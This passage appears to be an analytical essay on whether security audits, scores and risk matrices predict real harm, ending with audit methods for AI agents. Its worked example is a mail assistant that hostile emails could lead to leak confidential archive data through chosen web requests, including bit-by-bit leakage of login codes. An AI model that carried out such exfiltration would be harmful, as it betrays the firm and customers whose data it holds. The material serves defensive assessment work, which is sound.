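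Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker and consultancy, so it benefits if clients believe its questionnaire identifies the safeguards worth buying. The firms that filled it in also had a reason to answer "yes", since doing so could help them get insurance or a better price. The data are private, so independent researchers can't easily check the ratios.

### When nearly everyone answers "yes"

Insurers made many of these safeguards a condition of cover, and more firms adopted them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with endpoint detection, software that monitors computers for signs of an attack, rose from 82% to 91% in two years. The share with a target time for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. A firm can set a target by editing a policy, so the second increase doesn't prove that firms fixed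 flaws faster.

Once nearly every firm has a safeguard, asking whether a firm has it no longer separates safe firms from risky ones. Marsh McLennan's later study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), therefore examined how fully firms used their safeguards. It found that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm with full coverage was about 27% less likely to have a breach than one with a quarter of its computers covered, though a checklist would record "yes" for both.

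This is fairly direct evidence that partial and complete safeguards can be associated with different amounts of harm. It has the same weakness as the earlier ratios, because a firm that protects every laptop probably does other things well too.

### A certificate and a 92% difference

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection and timely software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation answers questions about itself and an assessor reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

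The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), summarises two studies of the scheme's five protections. In 2015, Such and colleagues analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the protections dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they looked at 137 flaws affecting at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms and found that the protections dealt fully with 69% and partly with another 29%. These studies support the choice of questions, but they don't compare breaches at certified and uncertified firms.

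The official evaluation didn't compare breaches either. Its researchers surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never had one. They chose not to count attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the protections helped against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that the scheme works.

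The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. The National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate supplied the figure. In an October 2024 speech, the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited it as proof that the scheme improves security.

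The insurance claims evidence doesn't prove that certification prevents breaches. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, and such a small minority may be unusually careful. Some did not volunteer, since 35% of those surveyed first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, but government suppliers may be unusual in other ways. Claims may also undercount breaches, because an organisation may not notice a breach or may decide not to claim for it.

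Still, these differences could explain the whole gap only if they made uncertified organisations 12.5 times as likely to make a claim. That seems a lot, so the protections probably prevent some losses, though the share of the 92% they account for is unknown.

### Certified shops with open doors

Businesses that take card payments must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and some have passed an assessment shortly before a major theft. The American retailer Target received its certification in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began copying card numbers from its tills, and they took some 40 million. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, had also passed an assessment before attackers broke into its network in 2008.

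In 2009 Ellen Richey, a senior risk executive at Visa, defended the standard by saying that no breached firm had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This defence is nearly impossible to test, because investigators search a breached firm for any requirement it missed and know where the attackers got in. Nobody searches the other certified firms as thoroughly, and many of them may have missed requirements too.

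A list of certified firms that suffered breaches doesn't show that certification is ineffective. Suppose 95% of firms are certified and certification halves a firm's risk of a breach. About 90% of breaches would still happen at certified firms, because there are so many of them.

Testing the certifiers is more informative. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 flaws they could switch on or off, then paid for scans from companies that check shops against the card industry's security standard. They fixed only the flaws they had to fix to get a certificate. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the official scanning rules, and shops with major flaws still received certificates.

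The researchers acted like a firm that cared only about passing. Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have ruled out certification. They didn't check which sites later suffered a theft.

A firm can also meet every requirement and still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues read the American standards for tax data, card payments and the electricity grid as literal checklists, looking for weaknesses that would remain if an organisation did exactly what each standard required. They found 148. Experts at organisations that use the standards reviewed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems, and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

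These were weaknesses rather than breaches, but they show one way a checklist can fail to predict breaches. A checklist for agents that left out page addresses would fail in the same way, even if the firm answered honestly.

### Which flaws will attackers use?

CVSS gives researchers a better test of graded scores, because thousands of flaws receive scores each year and investigators later discover which ones attackers used. Two measures are useful for comparing the scores with the outcomes:

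- **Precision** is the share of the chosen flaws that attackers exploit.
- **Coverage** is the share of the exploited flaws that the team chose.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 20 of them. If the security team fixes 50 flaws, including 10 of the 20, its precision is 20% and its coverage is 50%. If it fixes 100, including 14 of the 20, coverage rises to 70% but precision falls to 14%. A team can raise coverage by fixing more flaws, so a fair comparison uses each score to pick the same number of flaws.

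*Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) applied a method that doctors had used to link smoking with lung cancer. It compared flaws that attackers had exploited with otherwise similar flaws to see whether the exploited ones had higher CVSS scores. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than choosing one at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a better predictor of exploitation, and an attack tool on sale in a criminal market was better still.

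The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses evidence of this kind to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes the estimates daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that they draw on the flaw's age, its vendor, online discussion, public attack code and CVSS ratings. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that published research found EPSS had better precision and coverage than CVSS.

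A newer comparison, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), is less clear-cut. It reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after the flaw was published, so that neither system could benefit from hindsight, and then selected the top 5% of flaws under each system. The outcome was whether the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities during the following 180 days.

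| | Flaws published March–December 2025 | Flaws published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks for each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |
| Average catch from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly outperformed CVSS in 2025, with coverage of 40% against 12.5%. Its precision was only 0.83%, or about one catalogued flaw in every 120 it picked, because so few flaws reach the catalogue. CVSS did somewhat better than chance in both periods. The 2026 result is weak evidence because it depends on 11 flaws.

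The comparison between CVSS and EPSS also depends on how the researchers broke ties. CVSS allows only 101 scores, and so many flaws shared a score of 9.8 that CVSS alone decided few of the picks. In 2025, 1,678 of its 1,919 picks came from that tied group, from which the researchers chose the oldest flaws first. Other choices from the group would have caught between 3 and 9 flaws in 2025, still fewer than EPSS. In 2026 they would have caught between 1 and 5, so either system could have come out ahead. Agent scores could have the same problem, since most of OWASP's worked examples for AIVSS fell in the same band.

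Waiting 30 days also left out the flaws that attackers exploited fastest. By then, the government had catalogued 92 of the flaws from 2025, leaving 40 to predict. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from the seventh day, EPSS caught 23 of 60 and CVSS caught 14. *FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter the catalogue. FIRST released a new version of EPSS in June 2026, too late for this comparison.

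The scoring systems also disagree on which flaws are urgent. Koscinski and colleagues used four of them to rank 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) notes that only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four.

### From an exploited flaw to a harmed firm

An EPSS score of 60% means that attackers will probably use the flaw against somebody, not that a particular firm has a 60% chance of a breach. Koscinski and colleagues note that EPSS doesn't account for a firm's own defences or for how much damage an attack would do. The firm may not use the affected software at all. An EPSS score therefore can't serve as the chance of success in the expected-loss formula.

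Extending the 30-day forecast to a year is also risky. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) does this by assuming a constant 30-day probability, which it acknowledges is naive. On that assumption, a 30-day chance of 3.5% becomes about 35% over a year. But one of the flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo describe had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication, and by the thirtieth day its score for the next 30 days alone had reached 64%.

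In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu and colleagues tried to predict breaches directly, using 258 measurements that anyone could make from outside an organisation's network. These covered badly configured equipment and any spam, phishing or scanning that came from the network. The researchers trained a program on the measurements and tested it against reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had incidents and 10% of those that didn't.

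Even with those figures, most of the program's warnings would be wrong if breaches were rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 organisations will have a breach in a given year. The program would flag 90 of the 100 victims and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. An insurer could use the list to decide whom to question, but it would be unfair to refuse cover to everyone on it.

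Companies now sell ratings based on similar measurements. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations and found that measures from one such company, Bitsight, correlated with security incidents. Both companies have a commercial interest in that result. Still, a firm can't improve outside measurements just by changing its answers, as it can with a questionnaire.

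### Why the studies disagree

In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme explain how sensible precautions can appear to cause breaches. A firm's losses depend on its security, how many attackers it faces, and how much it exposes to them. Some studies that leave out attackers and exposure find that firms that spend more on security, or install more updates, suffer more attacks. When researchers account for both, better security is associated with fewer compromises, most clearly in studies that use several measures of security.

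Suppose, for example, that an audit cuts a firm's risk by a third, but large firms attract more attacks and are also more likely to buy audits.

| | Audited firms with a breach | Unaudited firms with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Small firms | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All firms | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

The audit helps firms of both sizes, yet a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it did harm.

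The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) contains real examples of these complications. Researchers interviewed the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities more than once between 2021 and 2025. In the latest round, 47% of large businesses that had an incident reported some effect on their work, compared with 36% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses may suffer more serious attacks or may be better at noticing the effects.

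Past incidents predicted later ones well. Excluding phishing, 57% of organisations that reported a harmful incident at their first interview reported another at their second, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident at the first. "Harmful" here includes incidents that only took up staff time. The gap is larger than for most of the questions in Marsh McLennan's study, although the two studies counted different kinds of incident.

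Organisations that had suffered harm were more likely to adopt all five Cyber Essentials protections afterwards. This can mislead a researcher who compares protections with incidents at a single moment, because the best-protected organisations will include many that improved only after an attack. Insurance can distort the figures in the same direction, because an insured firm may receive a payout if it reports an incident, while an uninsured firm may prefer not to report it.

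Selection can also make an audit look better than it is, if careful firms are more likely to seek it out. The biases therefore push in opposite directions, and they may not cancel out. The most convincing studies would record the audit result first, compare firms of similar size and attractiveness to attackers, and count incidents the same way at each firm.

Even a sound audit result goes out of date. In the third wave of the UK government survey, researchers sorted organisations into five groups by how many protective practices they had. Only 65% of those in the best-prepared group were still in it at their next interview. Some of the others may have had a breach after their protection weakened. Counting those breaches against the earlier assessment would make it look less accurate than it was.

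### No track record for agent audits

No published study appears to link an agent's audit result to later incidents. Dutta and Moharir's study and *AgentStripes* tested whether scores were consistent but did not compare them with later losses. For now, a firm that chooses one of these methods believing it predicts harm better is guessing.

Suppose 2% of agents that pass an audit and 4% of those that fail have an incident within a year. Researchers would need about 1,100 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A firm with 30 agents will learn almost nothing from its own incidents about whether audits predict them.

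Researchers would also struggle to assemble a group of agents that failed the audit, because a firm that trusts the audit will switch those agents off or restrict them. If any keep running, somebody has probably judged them safe despite the result. Researchers would also miss some incidents, since an attack like ShadowLeak leaves few signs for the victim to find.

A laboratory test would be quicker. Researchers could copy a few hundred agents, give the copies invented data and have several people audit them using each method. Separate teams could then attack every copy with equal effort and record how much data they stole or changed. The results would show whether the agents that did worst in the audits also lost the most in the attacks, but not how often real attacks happen.

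## Combining hard limits with grades

No method has a track record of predicting harm from agents, so a firm has little reason to rely on only one. It can set hard yes/no limits on the few combinations of capabilities it will never accept, as the Rule of Two does, and then grade the agents within those limits. An agent that breaks a hard limit fails, however good its grades are elsewhere. The grades help the firm decide which of the agents that pass to restrict or review first.

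If the firm only added up grades, an agent with a forbidden combination could still get a moderate total. How easily this happens depends on how the firm combines the grades.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose an assessor rates two agents from 0 to 1 on three capabilities.

| | Reads strangers' text | Reads private data | Egress | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
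| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 |

Agent A looks worse than Agent B if the assessor adds the ratings, but better if the assessor multiplies them. For data theft, multiplying is right, because Agent A has no way to send data out. Adding lets the ratings for different capabilities offset each other, even though a thief needs all three capabilities. When every rating is 0 or 1, multiplying gives the same result as Willison's AND rule.

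Adding makes sense when each capability can do harm by itself. If the columns were deleting records, making payments and publishing posts, Agent A could do two kinds of damage without limit, and the losses from separate accidents would add up. An expected-loss estimate multiplies within each route of attack and then adds the routes together. AIVSS adds its ten agent factors, even though some, such as plain-language control and powerful tools, matter mainly in combination.

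*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that multiplying ordinal ratings is not meaningful, so the result can depend on which numbers stand for the grades. Suppose one agent has a high and a low rating and another has two mediums. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, the products are 3 and 4, so the second agent looks worse. If they are 1, 3 and 10, the products are 10 and 9, so the first agent looks worse.

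Taking the lowest rating avoids this arithmetic and ranks the agents in the same order as the product, with 0 for Agent A and 0.5 for Agent B. *AgentStripes* cites the ML Test Score, a set of 28 tests for machine-learning systems, as a precedent. The ML Test Score takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team can't neglect any section. The drawback is that an agent rated (1, 1, 0.5) ties with Agent B.

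Both the product and the minimum fail badly if an assessor wrongly rates a partial capability as zero. The mail assistant might get 1 for strangers' text, 0.5 for its coded archive and 1 for egress, because it can write its own web addresses. The product is 0.5. An assessor who followed the AIVSS rubric, which gives read-only tools a 0, would rate egress 0 and get a product of 0, the same as for an assistant with no connection. The sum would fall only from 2.5 to 1.5, which still leaves some warning. An assessor who multiplies should therefore give a zero only when tests have confirmed that the capability is absent.

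### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations combine grades with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that these grids can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

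Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that applies an American military standard to two machines. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both spill often enough to get the top frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible and the 10 pounds as at least marginal, so the weekly spill gets the higher priority. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. An audit could similarly underrate an agent that leaks one customer record at a time.

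More detailed scales would reduce such errors but not eliminate them. Suppose a firm fails any risk with a likelihood of 1% to 10% if the loss would exceed $100,000, and passes it otherwise. It would pass a 9% chance of losing $90,000, an expected loss of $8,100, but fail a 2% chance of losing $110,000, an expected loss of $2,200. The same error can occur wherever a "pass" cell shares an edge with a "fail" cell, because the edges are horizontal or vertical, while risks with the same expected loss lie along a sloping curve that cuts through both cells.

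Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) states that a matrix needs at least three categories if every risk in the top category is to be larger than every risk in the bottom one, so a pass/fail matrix can't meet this standard. It adds that with two further conditions, a 3×3 matrix with three categories has only one valid layout. One condition is that a small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from the lowest priority to the highest. In the valid layout, the left column and bottom row get the lowest priority, the top right cell gets the highest, and the other three cells fall in between. In practice, few people follow such rules. JPT, an oil industry magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers had assigned colours inconsistently.

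Risk matrices do worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates Cox's proof, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the matrix divides each scale into low and high at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.40 is low on both scales, so it gets a low priority, and its size is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. A risk with severity 0.10 and frequency 0.65 gets a medium priority, but its size is only 0.065. In this example every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so ranking the risks at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

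Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the critique on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's example, with a correlation of −0.81, but every risk the matrix rated medium was still larger than every risk it rated low. The researchers found reversals only after they added four artificial data points. They did confirm that the matrix loses detail, since the largest "low" risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their result is only partly reassuring because they assigned the severity values by judgment and no real infection fell into the two highest priority categories.

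Other researchers have tried to improve matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices did not always help people understand risks better than plain text did. When each step on a scale stood for a fivefold increase, people did better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) derives its warning levels from probability forecasts, so that forecasters can later check them against what happened. Neither change makes assessors agree on the ratings. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that people rated the same leisure hazards very differently, even after long reflection.

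Cox's critique matters particularly for a firm that sets hard limits first. The limits remove agents whose risks are both likely and severe, so the remaining risks may be mostly either frequent and mild or rare and severe. A risk matrix ranks this mix of risks least accurately. For the remaining agents, the firm would do better to estimate losses or use a method that leads directly to an action.

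### From grades to actions

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads an assessor through a short series of questions to an action, without calculating a score. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) developed it as a possible replacement for CVSS, arguing in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that "Decisions are not numbers." They point out that CVSS scores are meant to be accurate only to within half a point. A flaw that scores 8.9, just below the Critical threshold, therefore has about a 40% chance of belonging above it.

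CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives a version for organisations that have to decide how soon to fix a flaw. It asks four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known attack, a public demonstration or active use by attackers?
- **Exposure:** is access to the system small, controlled or open?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- **Human impact:** is the harm to people and to the organisation's work low, medium, high or very high?

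The answers lead to one of four actions: defer, fix at the next scheduled maintenance, fix sooner than scheduled, or fix immediately. Only three of the 72 possible combinations of answers lead to an immediate fix, and all three include active exploitation and open exposure. In the tree, unlike in a sum, a very high impact can't make up for the absence of real attacks.

Researchers have published attacks similar to the one that exploits the mail assistant's flaw, anyone can email the assistant, and an attacker could automate the emails. If the human impact is low or medium, the tree's recommended action is to fix the flaw at the next scheduled maintenance. If criminals started using the attack, the action would become "sooner than scheduled". But the tree doesn't cover who can supply web addresses or who can see the requests, so agents need their own tree.

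OWASP's AIVSS team plans to use SSVC alongside its scores, so that a firm can turn a severity band into an action that suits its circumstances. A draft is open for contributions. The combination could help a firm that doesn't know what to do with a score of 8.5, but any mistake in the score would carry over into the action.

A tree also doesn't remove the need for judgment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version with five questions. According to *SSVC.pm* (2026), a guide to software that applies this version, the agency publishes answers to three of the questions for the flaws it reviews. Each organisation must judge the other two, which cover the effects on its own work and on public well-being. CISA (2022) deliberately leaves out "unknown" as an answer and instead makes the most reasonable assumption from past events. Agents have little history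 to support such assumptions, which strengthens the case for allowing "unknown" in agent audits. Spring and colleagues describe their trees as hypotheses that still need testing.

*AgentStripes* combines hard limits with grades. An agent can earn one stripe for each 12.5 points of its weighted score, but it must also meet minimum requirements for each level. When the researchers applied the scheme to 30 projects, the minimum requirements determined the levels, not the weights. In Dutta and Moharir's study, by contrast, new weights changed many of the labels. A firm that uses minimum requirements may therefore gain more from debating them than from debating weights. However, the evidence is limited because projects without test runs could earn at most two stripes, so the weighted score could have little effect on the results, and the researchers have not yet calibrated the minimum requirements.

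### Three audits of the mail assistant

The table applies each method to the mail assistant as it now runs, with open web access.

| Method | Verdict | Main assumptions | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Rule of Two) | Fail | Fetching a page counts as external communication. The archive is sensitive even without names. Nobody checks web requests. | Remove web access or have a person approve each request |
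| Graded (AIVSS) | 8.5, High | The CVSS base score is 7.0, the ten factors add up to 5 and the firm gets no credit for safeguards. | Fix before any Medium flaw, and reduce the factors rated 1, such as autonomy |
| Quantitative (expected loss) | $40,000 a year | The firm receives 200 hostile messages a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $20,000. | Pay $15,000 a year to restrict web access |

All three methods suggest that the firm should change the assistant, but they don't confirm one another, because each depends on the assessor knowing that a page request can carry text. An assessor who didn't know this would pass the assistant under the yes/no rule, find no flaw to score with AIVSS and estimate a loss of $0.

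The methods differ more in the changes they support. The yes/no rule directly identifies the web access as what to change. AIVSS is less helpful because the assistant's tools are already rated 0, so removing them can't lower that rating. Making the assistant's behaviour more predictable could cut the score by 0.3 without closing the leak. Only the expected-loss estimate compares the restriction with its cost. By that estimate, removing web access altogether would be better if the resulting delays cost less than $15,000 a year.

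A combined audit would start with a hard limit: no agent that reads both strangers' messages and confidential records may request a web address that a stranger can supply. The assistant fails, so the firm restricts it to 16 preselected pages on sites where outsiders can't open accounts. The assistant now passes, and the firm grades the remaining risks. For example, a hostile email could still make the assistant draft a misleading reply that the clerk approves, or reveal a little confidential information through its choice of pages. The firm might fix the first risk soon and accept the second.

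### A record for each partial capability

The mail assistant's pass depends on its limits continuing to work, so the firm needs a record of each one. The example below uses invented test results.

| | Web access | Request cap | Coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact permission** | Fetch 16 listed addresses, without following redirects | 10 requests in any 60 minutes, across all sessions | Read the archive with names replaced by codes, but not the key |
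| **Asset protected** | Archive text | Long messages, but not login codes | Customers' identities |
| **Bound** | 4 bits per request, to someone who can see the requests | 40 bits an hour, or 800 bits before staff respond | A similar attacker could probably name at most 8% of customers |
| **Evidence** | Software refused 200 other addresses in a test | Staff stopped a test leak after 20 hours | An agent with web search named 3 of 100 customers |
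| **Void if** | Somebody edits the list, a listed site changes hands or the software gets an update | The firm adds another agent or counts sessions separately | The archive gains new fields or better models become available |

Stating the exact permission avoids vague labels such as "read-only", which assessors can interpret in opposite ways. Naming the asset protected keeps people from relying on a limit to protect something it doesn't cover. For example, an agent limited to 16 pages and 10 requests an hour could still leak a six-digit login code. The code contains about 20 bits, and each choice of page can convey 4 bits, so five requests are enough to reveal it to someone who can see them.

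The bound needs a unit so that the firm can compare it with the asset. For coded names, the bound comes from a statistical estimate. If an agent identifies 3 of 100 randomly chosen customers, the share of all customers it could identify is below about 8%, with 95% confidence. That could still be as many as 80 of 1,000 customers, and a more capable attacker could identify more.

The last row matters because a limit can fail even if no one changes the agent. CERT/CC notes that a firewall rule that reduces a system's exposure "is only valid until someone changes the rule." CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* recommends dating every decision and noting which version of the method the assessor used. An agent's record should also name the model and software versions, so that a later assessor can tell whether the evidence still applies.

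### What the combined audit costs

Detailed records take time. If the firm has 30 agents with four partial capabilities each, it needs 120 records. At three hours per record, including tests, that is 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. A three-question checklist for the same agents would need only 90 short answers. The firm also has to repeat some tests whenever a change voids a result, which could happen every month for a product with frequent updates. It can avoid much of this work by removing partial capabilities that its agents rarely use, since it then only has to test that they are gone.

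People will also disagree about the thresholds. A sales team might want to add a supplier's website to the 16 pages, while the security team worries that outsiders can create accounts there. The written rule settles this only if someone can find out how the site works. The grades cause similar disputes, because the firm still has to decide how much harm it will accept. If the firm sets these thresholds before anyone audits a particular agent, it is harder for a team to change them to get its own agent approved.

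The most dangerous drawback is false assurance from untested limits. A precise entry such as "4 bits per request" looks more trustworthy than "restricted web access", even if the assessor copied the list of allowed addresses from a manual and never tried to reach another site. To avoid this, the firm can treat every untested limit as absent, much as AIVSS gives no credit for unproven safeguards. Some safe agents would then have to wait for tests, but their owners would have a reason to run those tests.
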